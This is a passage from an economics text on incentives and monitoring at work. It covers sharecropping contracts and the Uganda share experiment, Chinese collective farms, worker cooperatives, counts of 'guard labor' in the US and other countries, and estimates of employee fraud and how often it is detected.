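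Researchers can study work with windshields, trees and groceries because somebody was already counting the output. Lazear and Shaw (2007) explain in *Personnel Economics* that firms tend to pay for performance where it is cheap to measure. In a survey they cite, bonuses made up over 40 percent of total pay for salespeople and less than 2 percent for nurses, social workers and administrative assistants. Hoffman and Stanton caution that most studies of individual productivity cover jobs in which an employer can attribute output to one person.

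Firms that switch to piece rates are those that expect to gain from it. Safelite's profits rose, and measurement cost it little extra because its computer system already counted installations for other reasons. Lazear warns against concluding that piece rates are good in general, since firms that keep hourly wages may be avoiding high measurement costs or a drop in quality. The 22 percent gain therefore probably overstates what a typical employer would get from the same reform.

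Shirking could still be worse in jobs where nobody can count the output. Even when it paid hourly wages, Safelite could see how many windshields each installer fitted and dismiss the slowest. A ministry cannot do this with policy advisers. But people on fixed salaries are usually still rewarded for effort. Lazear and Shaw describe promotion as a contest in which a large pay gap between ranks makes the people below work harder, though it can also tempt them to undermine their rivals. The callers who stayed honest without much checking suggest that many people also take pride in their work.

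Newer research covers some of these jobs. Hoffman and Stanton report that teachers, doctors and lawyers also respond to performance pay, so professional pride evidently does not make them work as hard as they can. But a loan officer at a commercial bank can work long hours and approve many loans without checking the borrowers carefully, and the bank may not find out for years.

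## Who keeps the output: sharecropping, collective farms and worker-owned firms

An employer who cannot see how carefully people work can still let them keep part of what they produce, as piece rates do for workers who install windshields or plant trees. Sharecropping is a much older version of this arrangement. A landlord who lives in town can measure the harvest but not the weeding, and sharecroppers pay him a fixed fraction of the crop instead of a fixed rent. Adam Smith and Alfred Marshall both argued that sharecroppers would put too little into the land, because the landlord takes part of whatever they add.

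### What a tenant's share should do to the harvest

Suppose each unit of a tenant's effort *e* adds *v* to the value of the harvest. Effort also brings tiredness and lost time, which he counts as a loss of *e*²/(2*c*), so each extra unit is harder than the last, and a larger *c* makes effort easier. If he keeps a share *a* of the crop, his net gain is *ave* − *e*²/(2*c*). One more unit of effort brings him *av* and adds *e*/*c* to his loss, so he stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *avc*. The harvest is then worth *ve* = *acv*², which is proportional to the share he keeps.

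The table shows a farm on which *cv*² is $100.

| Tenant's share | Harvest | Cost of effort | Harvest minus effort | Landlord's income | Tenant's income minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| 75% | $75.00 | $28.13 | $46.88 | $18.75 | $28.13 |
| 100% | $100.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0.00 | $50.00 |

Raising the tenant's share from a half to three-quarters increases the harvest by half. The joint gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, rises by only a quarter, because the tenant works harder to grow the extra crop. A share can also be too high. A tenant who received $1.20 for every dollar of crop would grow $120 worth at an effort cost of $72, leaving $48, which is less than the $50 from a 100 percent share. Ray makes the same point about the 100 percent share in *Land*.

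If the landlord can charge only a share of the crop, he does best with one-half, since *a*(1 − *a*) is largest there. Half is also a very common split around the world, although the match depends on the cost of effort assumed in the model. Both sides could do better with a fixed rent. If the tenant keeps the whole crop and pays $30, the landlord has $30 instead of $25 and the tenant has $20 instead of $12.50.

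Yet sharecropping has lasted for centuries, and Ray explains this mainly by risk. If a drought halves the $100 harvest, a tenant who owes $30 in rent has $20 left for work that cost him $50. A sharecropper would owe only part of whatever grew. A poor tenant may gladly give up some income for this protection, and a rich landlord can afford to provide it, so part of the lost output is the price of insuring the tenant.

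### An experiment with 304 tenants

Comparing farms under different contracts is a poor test of the model, because better farmers may hold out for better terms. *Moral Hazard* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment in Uganda. The researchers worked with BRAC, a development organization that rented plots of about half an acre to young women and gave them seeds and training. In 2014, a total of 304 women in 237 villages signed contracts to keep half their crop. The researchers randomly divided the villages into groups only after the women had signed, so the terms each group received could not affect who signed up.

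One group kept the half share, and another learned that they could keep 75 percent. A larger share also raises a woman's expected income and makes it vary more, and either effect could change how she farms. A third group therefore kept the half share and received extra cash at harvest, which was a fixed sum for half of the women and partly decided by lottery for the others.

Tenants who owe half their crop have more reason to hide some of it than tenants who owe a quarter, so the researchers sent agriculture students to estimate the crop shortly before harvest, using small sample squares on each plot. Women who kept half grew an average of $95 worth of crops, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Women who kept three quarters grew about $151 worth, or 60 percent more, compared with the 50 percent increase the model predicted.

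The cash made little difference on average. The third group grew crops worth $5 more than the women who only kept the half share, a difference that could easily be chance. But women who got the fixed sum grew $18 more, and the study was too small to reliably distinguish that from either zero or the effect of the larger share. Some of the 60 percent could therefore have come from feeling better off.

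A landlord looking for idle tenants would have missed most of this loss, because the women with the larger share reported working about as long on their plots as the others did. But they spent more than twice as much on fertilizer, owned tools worth 30 percent more and got eight more days of unpaid help from family and friends. They also took more risks by growing more peanuts and tomatoes, which depend more on rain than beans do. Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the gain to the extra inputs and half to the riskier crops, although they had to take their estimate of the payoff to risk-taking from other research.

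Tenants who kept half the crop produced 37.5 percent less than those who kept three quarters (1 − 1/1.6), which means the larger share raised output by 60 percent. The data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 21 to 97 percent, or a loss of 17 to 49 percent under the half share. The gain was 69 percent in the first season and 27 percent in the second, when the women heard about their new terms about three months late. Women with more schooling responded more strongly. For a tenant with the schooling of an average Ugandan tenant farmer, the researchers' figures suggest an effect about 40 percent smaller, or a gain of roughly 35 percent. The trial's registry entry, Burchardi's *Moral Hazard* (2018), was made three years after data collection ended, so it could not commit the team to a method of analysis in advance.

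All these percentages refer to gross output. Burchardi and colleagues calculate that a woman with the half share would need a guaranteed extra $45 to $55 a season to be as well off as one with the larger share, assuming ordinary caution about risk. The landlord loses about $10. Together they gain about $35 to $45, compared with $56 of extra crop, and even that figure doesn't account for the value of leisure.

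Landlords would have little reason to offer the better contract, since their income falls by 20 percent. Selim Gulesci, one of the researchers, told Todesco that policymakers would have to sponsor it and perhaps compensate landlords (*Field Experiment Finds a Simple Change that Could Boost Agricultural Productivity*). A tenant could in principle pay the landlord a fixed fee for a larger share of the crop. But BRAC had chosen sharecropping because most of its potential tenants lacked credit and feared a bad harvest.

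### Owned and rented plots on the same farm

A landlord who knows his tenants may lose much less. In *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, Shaban (1987) compared plots that the same household owned and sharecropped in eight Indian villages, which removes differences in skill between farmers. According to Ray, output per acre was 33 percent higher on the owned plots, and 16 percent higher after Shaban adjusted for irrigation and soil. Men in the family put in 21 percent more labor per acre on the owned plots, and women 47 percent more.

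A gap of 16 percent means that the sharecropped plots lost 14 percent. The simple model predicts a loss of 50 percent with a half share. Effort may respond less to rewards than the model assumes, but landlords also have other ways to get it. In 1969 the economist Steven Cheung argued that a landlord can write the amount of work into the contract and check that the tenant does it. D. Gale Johnson had pointed out in 1950 that leases are usually short, so a tenant who farms badly may lose the land. Braido (2003), in *Insurance and Incentives in Sharecropping*, traces both arguments.

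Landlords in some of the Indian villages also paid half the cost of seeds and fertilizer. A tenant who gets half the benefit of fertilizer and pays half its cost has the same reason to use it as an owner does. The women in Uganda had to buy their own fertilizer, which may help explain why their share mattered so much more. Shaban concluded from the remaining gap that landlords did not enforce effort effectively, but the gap is small, which suggests that they may have enforced a good deal of effort.

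Land quality is a harder problem for Shaban's comparison, because owners may keep their best plots and rent out the rest. Braido (2005), in *Evidence on the Incentive Properties of Share Contracts*, studied the same Indian villages and found that owner-farmed plots were worth 17 percent more per acre. After he adjusted for visible land features, owner-farmed plots still produced about 23 percent more than sharecropped ones. That gap disappeared once he also accounted for the labor and materials used on each plot.

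This last result cannot settle the argument, since Marshall's complaint was that sharecroppers use less labor and materials. Braido's better test compares how much one more day of work would add to the harvest on rented and owned plots. If sharecroppers hold back, it should add more on rented plots. He found no difference, which suggests that tenants used less labor and materials because the land was worse. But his test assumes a particular mathematical relation between inputs and harvest. The Ugandan result does not, because women received the larger share at random.

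Other studies mostly find small losses. *Marshall Meets Lewis* (Ahmed, Mallick and Roy Chowdhury, 2025) compared rice plots farmed by the same household in Bangladesh and found that sharecropped plots produced 4.2 percent less from the same inputs. The shortfall per acre was probably larger, because tenants also used about 12 percent less labor on those plots. Both gaps disappeared in households with three or more men of working age. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these men had little other work, so even half of a small addition to the harvest was worth working for.

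Feelings about the contract can also matter. In *Unfair Incentives*, a field experiment in Ethiopia, tenant farmers did a task resembling farm work under several kinds of contract. They produced about 11 percent less under sharecropping than under a fixed rent, and no more than for a fixed wage. Those who were sharecroppers in real life brought the average down. Interviews suggested that they resented the split, and the model doesn't include resentment.

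### From production teams to household farms

Chinese collective farms weakened the link between work and reward much further. In the 1970s, a production team of about 20 to 30 households typically farmed its land collectively and divided the net income according to work points, which members earned largely by turning up. A supervisor could count the days each person worked but could not measure how carefully they had transplanted the rice.

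From 1979, teams began to assign plots to individual households. Each household delivered a quota and kept the rest, much like a tenant paying a fixed rent. About 1 percent of teams had made the change by the end of 1979 and 98 percent by the end of 1983. Justin Yifu Lin (1992) used differences in timing between provinces to separate the effect of household farming from the effects of higher crop prices and greater fertilizer use. He estimated that household farming raised output from the same inputs by about 20 percent and accounted for nearly half of the 42 percent growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

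Lin estimated that team farms produced about 17 percent less than households could have with the same inputs. But provinces did not switch to household farming at random, and poor ones where collectives had failed badly often switched early. Other economists attribute more of the gain to new seeds, especially hybrid rice. The gain also includes any improvement from letting households decide when to plant, which would have helped even if every team member had worked willingly.

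### The 1/*N* problem

When *N* people share their output equally, the *a* in the tenant's equation is 1/*N*. Each member's effort is then *vc*/*N*, so the group produces only 1/*N* of what it would if each member received the full value of their work. That would be half for two partners, 4 percent for a team of 25 households, and 0.5 percent for a cooperative with 200 members.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed their profit-keeping monitor as the answer in 1972. In 1982 Bengt Holmström proved a more general result: when nobody can observe individual effort, no rule that divides the whole output among the members will lead them all to choose the best level of effort. Each member would need to receive a full dollar for every dollar he adds, so a team of ten would have to pay out ten dollars for every extra dollar it earned.

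Under Holmström's solution, the members share the output if they reach a target, and an outsider takes it if they fall short. Each member knows that slacking could lose him his whole share. But the members need to trust the outsider, since he profits when they fail, and bad weather could leave the team with nothing even if everyone had worked well.

Continental Airlines introduced a weaker form of output sharing in 1995, promising each of its 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month in which the airline ranked among the top five in the industry for punctuality. One baggage handler has almost no effect on a national ranking, so the 1/*N* calculation implies that the bonus should have achieved nothing. Marc Knez and Duncan Simester (2001) found that punctuality improved more at airports where Continental used its own staff than at airports where it used contractors, who did not qualify for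 the bonus. They credit small work groups, in which people could see who was delaying a flight and complain about it.

The threat of leaving may also discourage slacking within a group. Lin argued in 1990 that China's early farm cooperatives worked tolerably well because hard-working families could withdraw if others slacked. In 1958 the government made membership compulsory. Productivity collapsed, and Lin blamed the loss of that threat. His explanation is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of bad weather, heavy grain seizures and disastrous planning in the same years.

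### Mills and firms that belong to their workers

Worker cooperatives are a more direct test, because members own the firm, divide its profit and usually have one vote each. Plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest are convenient to study because, from the 1920s, cooperative mills competed for decades with conventional mills that made the same product with similar machines. A cooperative might have had a couple of hundred members, most paid the same hourly rate.

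These cooperative mills had fewer foremen than their rivals, although the 1/*N* reasoning implies that they should have needed many. The political scientist Edward Greenberg (1986) reported one or two supervisors per shift in the cooperatives, compared with six or seven in a conventional mill. A manager at a mill that had given up cooperative ownership told him that it now needed more foremen because the owners used to supervise themselves.

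Ben Craig and John Pencavel (1995) estimated that the cooperatives produced 6 to 14 percent more than the main conventional mills from the same inputs, which means the conventional mills produced about 6 to 12 percent less than the cooperatives. The cooperatives' smaller number of foremen could explain a good part of this gap, since having five fewer supervisors on a shift of 80 people frees about 6 percent of the labor. The estimate does not measure how much effort the cooperatives' members still held back.

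European comparisons also do not show the predicted collapse. Will Bartlett and colleagues (1992) matched cooperatives in north-central Italy with similar private firms and found higher productivity in the cooperatives. In France, Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago (2012) found cooperatives at least as productive as conventional firms in every industry they studied. They estimated that conventional firms in several industries would produce more with their existing staff and equipment if they organized work as the cooperatives did.

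Gabriel Burdín (2014) studied the survival of firms in Uruguay rather than their output. Excluding the very smallest firms, he found that worker-managed firms were 29 percent less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional ones. This is indirect evidence about effort, because members can accept lower pay in a bad year to save their jobs, and a firm may survive that way without being especially productive. Italian cooperatives seem to do something similar. Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi (2006) found that wages in the cooperatives were about 14 percent lower than in conventional firms and less stable, while employment was more stable.

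Employees who own shares in an ordinary company usually have a much smaller stake and little say in how it is run. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) combined 102 samples covering nearly 57,000 firms and found a correlation of only 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. Chris Doucouliagos (1995) combined 43 earlier studies and found that profit sharing and ownership were associated with higher productivity, more strongly in firms that workers controlled.

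Group size seems to matter among American companies. E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet (2014) found that employee share plans covering less than 5 percent of the stock raised the total value for workers and shareholders in firms of moderate size, but had weaker effects in firms with very many employees. Larger plans had less effect on average, partly because managers often adopted them to save cash or fend off a takeover. The 1/*N* problem is therefore real, but much smaller than the formula implies.

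### Who joins, who watches and who decides

Mutual monitoring probably explains much of why the mills performed better than the formula predicts. A plywood worker could see whether the next person on the line was careless, and part of the waste came out of his own income. His financial reason to complain was small, since he too would recover just 1/*N* of the loss. But complaining takes little effort, and most people dislike working harder than a colleague who earns the same.

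Selection effects make the comparisons hard to interpret. People who buy a share in a mill may be unusually willing to work without a foreman, and cooperatives may form mainly in trades where members can easily check on one another. Cooperatives that failed early are often missing from the data. The French and Italian results therefore do not show what would happen if workers took ownership of an ordinary steel company.

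A 1980 land reform in El Salvador provides better evidence on that question. The government turned estates into worker cooperatives if their owner held more than 500 hectares in total, and left smaller holdings alone. Eduardo Montero (2022) compared estates whose owners were on either side of that limit. The cooperatives grew less sugar, coffee and other cash crops and were less productive at growing them, but they grew more staple food and were more productive at it. Workers' incomes rose and became more equal. Members had to share the proceeds of cash crops through the cooperative but could more easily keep food for themselves, so the pattern fits the tenant's equation quite well.

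Worker ownership also creates conflicts that a single owner would not have. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann (1996) argued that the main cost of worker ownership is making decisions together, and that this is why it is most common where members do similar work. A member about to retire may prefer a bigger payout to a new machine, and workers in a department due to close will vote to keep it open. These conflicts are mostly agency costs, like turf disputes between departments.

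Equal pay removes a common cause of disputes, but it can drive away the most productive members. Burdín (2016) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay had a narrower range of pay than conventional firms and that their most able members were more likely than others to leave.

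## The share of workers who supervise and guard

Cooperative plywood mills ran with far fewer foremen than conventional ones, so much of what a conventional mill paid its foremen evidently went to keeping other people at work. Adding up such jobs across an economy measures what a country spends on monitoring, without requiring an estimate of how much effort workers hold back. The best-known count of this kind is Bowles and Jayadev's *Guard Labor* (2004), which starts from the economist Vilfredo Pareto's distinction between effort that produces goods and effort that appropriates goods others have produced. Bowles and Jayadev define guard labor as work that enforces claims or protects property, as opposed to work that makes something.

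### Who counts as guard labor

The widest version of the count covers supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, the armed forces, civilians who work for the military or make its equipment, unemployed people and prisoners. Bowles and Jayadev wanted to add the makers of locks, alarms and private guns, but had no data on them.

Supervisors are the largest group and the hardest to identify. Bowles and Jayadev used a government dictionary that describes over a thousand occupations, and picked those in which people deal with others mainly as supervisors. In 1979 these occupations made up 11.7 percent of the labor force. As a check, they used a survey from about the same time in which the sociologist Erik Olin Wright asked workers what authority they had. In that survey, 19.7 percent had more than one subordinate and decided their tasks, tools or pace of work. The share who could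 affect their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal was 15.4 percent, and 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority.

The 11.7 and 10.6 percent figures partly cover different people, so their close match is less reassuring than it looks. In Wright's survey, 15 percent of managers had no supervisory authority, and more than half of professionals and technicians had some. These errors roughly cancel in the American total for that year, but they might not in another country or decade.

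### Enforcement rents

Bowles and Jayadev include unemployed people and prisoners, who guard nothing, because their situation makes the threat of dismissal or prison effective. The argument about dismissal goes back to Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), who asked why a worker should fear losing a job if he could get an equally good one the next day.

In a simplified version, slacking is worth *c* to the worker, and his employer catches and dismisses slackers with probability *p*. If keeping the job is worth *v* to him and losing it would leave him with *z*, he will work properly as long as *p*(*v* − *z*) ≥ *c*. Bowles and Jayadev call *v* − *z* an enforcement rent. If slacking is worth $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the job has to be worth at least $10,000 more to him than his next best option. If the employer doubles the chance of catching him, $5,000 is enough.

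An employer can create this rent by paying more than the market wage. Other employers have the same problem, and if they all raise wages, no job pays better than the rest. But firms then hire fewer people, so a dismissed worker faces a period of unemployment. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, some unemployment always remains, because without it workers would have no reason to work hard.

Pay and supervision are therefore partial substitutes, and countries seem to combine them differently. Relative to its labor force, Sweden had two-fifths fewer supervisors than Norway, but its unemployment rate was one and a half times as high. The United States had less than half the unemployment of Spain or Greece and 50 percent more supervisors. Bowles and Jayadev argue that employers rely too much on supervisors because they treat higher wages and supervision alike as costs, even though a higher wage is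 a transfer from the owner to the worker, while a supervisor could have produced something instead. This argument works for a single firm, but if every firm raised pay, some people might lose their jobs, and the economy would lose their output.

Counting all the unemployed as guard labor overstates the amount of guard labor. Some of them are between jobs because finding a suitable vacancy takes time, which is a coordination cost and would exist even if nobody shirked. Bowles and Jayadev remove some of the unemployment that has other causes by using years when the economy was at its peak.

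### The American count since 1890

The table gives their estimates as percentages of the US labor force. The column for guards, military and prisoners is the total minus supervisors and the unemployed.

| Year | Supervisors | Guards, military and prisoners | Unemployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 18.9 |
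| 1966 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 26.1 |

This is the source of the often repeated claim that one American worker in four does guard labor. Supervisors account for about three-quarters of the rise since 1890, and more than half of their increase falls between 1929 and 1948. Large firms with many foremen spread in those years, but Bowles and Jayadev also changed sources, using the census category of managers and administrators for the years before the Second World War and job descriptions for most of the later ones. They report that the two sources agree closely in other years, but a sevenfold rise in 19 years still looks suspicious. The growth from 1948 to 2002 is more reliable, at 60 percent for supervisors and 38 percent for the total.

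Bowles and Jayadev have described the rise since 1890 as both fourfold and fivefold. Arnold Kling, in a 2007 Econlib post, quotes them as saying that guard labor's share had increased fourfold, which fits the totals in the table (26.1/6.0 = 4.4). The fivefold figure comes from their *New York Times* article *One Nation Under Guard* (2014), which uses a narrower definition. It counts private guards, police, the armed forces, prison and court officials, the military's civilian employees and weapons makers, a total of 5.2 million people in 2011. In a passage that The Society Pages reproduces, they say they have "elsewhere adopted a broader definition" that includes prisoners and supervisors.

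The 5.2 million made up about 3.4 percent of the labor force, so a fivefold rise implies a share of roughly 0.7 percent in 1890. This is consistent with the table's 1.0 percent, which includes prisoners. The wide total grew more slowly because unemployed people made up 70 percent of it in 1890, and their share of the labor force hardly changed afterward. Without them, the total would have risen almost twelvefold, from 1.8 to 21.3 percent.

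### Sweden and inequality

The comparison with Sweden also depends on the definition. The American share is four times the Swedish one by the narrow definition and a little over twice by the wide one. Supervisors made up 4.4 percent of the Swedish labor force and about three times that share of the American one. In Wright's data, 39 percent of American craft workers supervised someone, compared with 10 percent of Swedish ones, so the gap is not just a result of generous American job titles. The mix of industries doesn't seem to explain such gaps in general either. In African manufacturing, Zambian firms had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms after an adjustment for industry.

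Across eight rich countries, Bowles and Jayadev found a correlation of 0.91 between income inequality and guard labor, and 0.71 between income inequality and supervisors alone. They suggest that people resist arrangements they consider unfair, which makes those arrangements expensive to enforce, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Managers are well paid, so having more of them could make incomes more unequal. Kufenko and Geloso (2017) propose in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?* that the war on drugs has weakened institutions and trust, which leads employers to spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves.

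Comparisons within one country avoid some of the differences in law and culture between countries. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found more guard labor in local labor markets with greater inequality and fewer union members. By their count, guard labor's share rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. They also found that a larger share of supervisors lowered other workers' wages, as expected if supervision replaces enforcement rents.

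All these counts leave out monitoring that isn't part of anyone's job. Switzerland had less than half the American share, but Bowles and Jayadev note that the Swiss may rely more on informal pressure. They suggest that Americans are more likely to call the police about a noisy party than to call the neighbor giving it.

### A count for 2025

Most of the numbers for a current estimate come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. That survey excludes prisoners and the armed forces. The armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and slightly older data in the Economic Policy Institute's *The carceral state and the labor market* put the number of prisoners at more than 2.1 million. The percentages in the table are shares of a labor force of 172 million, including the armed forces.

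| Group | Millions | Percent of labor force |
|---|---|---|
| Police, guards, prison officers and similar | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Armed forces | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| **Narrow total** | **4.2** | **2.4** |
| Managers | 20.9 | 12.1 |
| **Total with managers** | **25.1** | **14.6** |
| Unemployed | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Prisoners | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| **Widest total** | **34.5** | **20.0** |

The row for police and guards excludes fire services. Quartz criticized a chart in the 2014 article because the chart's category of protective workers included firefighters and animal-control officers, and only about a third of the category were private guards. The narrow total is below the 2011 figure of 5.2 million partly because it omits weapons makers, court officials and the military's civilian staff. Newer figures would change little. The Bureau's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*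 lists 21.2 million managers and 3.2 million protective workers, including firefighters, for the third quarter of 2026.

The number of managers is the least reliable part of this estimate. It comes from a survey of households, whereas the Bureau's survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), found only 11.1 million managers in 155.5 million jobs. Part of the gap exists because the employer survey excludes many self-employed people, and part presumably because some employees describe their jobs as more senior than their employers do. Using the employers' figure lowers the total including managers from 15 percent of the labor force to 9 percent. But neither figure for managers includes lower-level supervisors, such as the 1.2 million who run offices full time (FRED, *Employed full time*) or the 0.8 million on construction sites. US statisticians have also revised their list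 of occupations since 2002, so the drop from 15.7 percent to 12.1 percent doesn't show that supervision has declined.

### How much of a supervisor's work is discipline

Kling objects that if supervisors merely took what workers produce, a firm could make money by supervising less, and workers could quit and become their own bosses. He prefers the view of the economic historian Douglass North, who attributed about half of US output to processing transactions but thought this work made production more efficient.

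Competing firms are unlikely to pay supervisors who are useless to them, and Bowles and Jayadev's argument doesn't assume that they do. In their model, monitoring raises effort, so an employer who dropped it would lose money, and they say that guard labor may be necessary. A foreman can be worth his salary because workers would otherwise slack off, but he would have much less to do if everyone in the mill wanted the same result.

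Kling's point about self-employment holds in some trades. Before American trucking companies installed trip recorders in the 1980s, drivers who owned their trucks competed well on runs where the interests of drivers and companies differed most. Owner-drivers paid for their own fuel and repairs, so they had no reason to drive too fast. The basic recorders gave a company data only after the truck had returned, so they could not help it coordinate trips. Yet once companies had them, owner-drivers lost a significant share of the market, and company drivers with recorders slowed down. Many workers cannot choose self-employment because they cannot afford the truck.

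The objection that supervisors also plan, train and coordinate is much more serious. Bowles and Jayadev concede that foremen solve technical problems as well as watching people, and one of their results suggests that this other work matters a great deal. Poorer countries had half as many supervisors as unemployed people, while countries with incomes above $10,000 a head had 20 percent more supervisors than unemployed people. They found this puzzling, and one of their explanations is that skilled production requires more training and problem solving. If so, part of the rise since 1890 is a rise in training and coordination.

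Wright's survey allows a rough division of supervisors by authority. About 9 percent of the labor force directed other people's work but could not reward or punish them, and most of what they did was probably coordination. Another 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority, and researchers would need to know how they spent their hours to estimate how much of their work was coordination. A diary could separate checking attendance from teaching or scheduling, but some tasks fit more than one category. An editor who reads a junior reporter's draft, for example, is both checking the work and teaching.

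Studies that measure how bosses affect output can get around this problem. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton (2015) studied a large company that recorded the output of its technology-based service workers. They estimated that replacing one of the worst bosses with one of the best raised a team's output by about as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. Much of a good boss's effect lasted after a worker moved to another boss, which suggests that it came from teaching rather than watching.

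Evidence from the plywood mills suggests the opposite. If the cooperatives' one or two foremen were enough to plan and coordinate a shift, about three-quarters of the six or seven foremen in a conventional mill were there to enforce discipline. That share is probably too high for most workplaces, since the cooperatives' members watched each other and had chosen to join.

In the employer survey, managers hold 7 percent of jobs but earn on average about twice the general wage, so they receive 15 percent of all wages. If discipline takes between a quarter and three-quarters of their time, it uses about 4 to 11 percent of the wage bill. Spending that time on equally valuable production instead would raise output by 4 to 13 percent. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and the calculation omits foremen whom the survey does not class as managers. It also omits police and soldiers, because they would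 still have work if everyone inside a firm agreed. It excludes the effort that employees withhold despite being supervised, which is part of the residual loss.

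## Fraud, embezzlement and employee theft

Organizations employ supervisors and guards partly to prevent employee theft, but some employees steal anyway. The best-known estimate of the loss is that organizations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year. It comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators.

### Where the 5 percent comes from

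The 5 percent figure in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is the opinion of fraud examiners, not a sum of recorded losses. Calculating it would require knowing about every fraud in a typical organization, including undiscovered ones. Examiners also spend their careers in organizations where somebody has stolen, which may lead them to overestimate how common theft is.

ACFE then takes 5 percent of gross world product, which was $111 trillion in 2024, and arrives at a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. But the 5 percent is a share of revenue, not of product. World product counts only the value that each producer adds, while revenue also covers what a company spends on purchases from other companies. The world's combined revenue is therefore much larger than its product, and 5 percent of it would be much more than $5.5 trillion.

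In the same report, examiners described 2,402 completed investigations in 143 countries and territories, with losses totaling more than $3.4 billion. The global projection is about 1,600 times that total. The cases cannot be used to estimate what share of revenue organizations lose, because ACFE did not collect matching data on organizations without a fraud.

The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000, so a few very large frauds account for most of the money. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, and three-quarters cost $600,000 or less. Even if every case in the lower three-quarters had cost the maximum for its quartile, those cases would have made up only about 12 percent of the total, so the costliest quarter accounts for at least 87 percent. A company may lose very little for years and then lose millions, so an average taken from a small group of companies depends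 heavily on whether one of them has just had a very large fraud.

Even the median is probably too high for an ordinary fraud, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had recently investigated, and nearly a third of the examiners had worked on more than 20 cases in two years. ACFE capped the most extreme losses before calculating the mean, which lowers it. But for false financial statements, ACFE recorded the size of the misstatement, which can raise the mean because a company that exaggerates its profits by $1 million has not necessarily lost $1 million.

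A single percentage is also a poor fit for both large and small organizations. The median loss per fraud was between $100,000 and $126,000 in all four size groups, and was highest in organizations with fewer than 100 employees. A loss of that size could close a small builder's business but would barely affect a multinational's finances. Large organizations may have more frauds, but the case count cannot establish whether they have enough to lose the same share of revenue as small ones.

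### Known losses and missing stock

A survey of American public companies gives a much lower figure. In *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), by ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, employees and board members reported their own company's revenue and known fraud losses. The median loss was 1.07 percent of revenue in 2023 and 1.06 percent in 2024. These figures include fraud by outsiders such as hackers, customers and suppliers. Respondents considered all three more likely than fraud by insiders, so employees probably caused only part of these losses.

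Respondents also guessed how much a typical public company loses to fraud, including undetected fraud. Board members said 2 percent, employees 3 percent, and outsiders such as consultants, auditors and regulators 4 percent. Outsiders may know more about what companies miss, but companies are also more likely to call them in when something has gone wrong. The survey had only 396 usable responses, all from people who chose to take part, so it can't show which group is closest.

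Shops can measure some undetected theft by comparing the stock on their shelves with their records. In the National Retail Federation's 2023 survey, American retailers reported that missing stock had cost them an average of 1.6 percent of sales in the previous year. They attributed 29 percent of this loss to employee theft, or a little under 0.5 percent of sales. They attributed another 36 percent to theft by outsiders, and most of the rest to errors and faulty procedures.

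The 1.6 percent figure is more reliable than the breakdown by culprit, since a retailer often cannot tell whether a customer or a clerk took a missing item. In 2023 the federation withdrew its claim that organized crime had caused nearly half of retailers' losses. Stock counts also miss frauds such as padded expense claims, but they make it unlikely that shop staff steal close to 5 percent of sales.

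### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

Unlike stolen stock, false accounts leave no missing goods to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest auditing firms in the United States. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large public companies were Andersen clients and had to find new auditors. The new auditors, short sellers and journalists all had good reason to look for similar fraud at these companies.

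The method rests on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If both are true, the detection rate in normal times is

share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If investigators caught fraud at 2 percent of the other companies and 6 percent of the former Andersen clients, for example, they would normally catch one fraud in three.

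| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33 percent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 percent. The estimate combines the first two rows, because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of problems.

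The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other companies, holds up well. They had looked no worse on eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct before the collapse, and there was again no clear difference from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. The second assumption, that the new auditors caught every fraud, is less plausible. If they missed some, the true detection rate is lower than 33 percent. The rate could also be higher than 33 percent, since nervous auditors may have insisted on corrections that they would normally have let pass.

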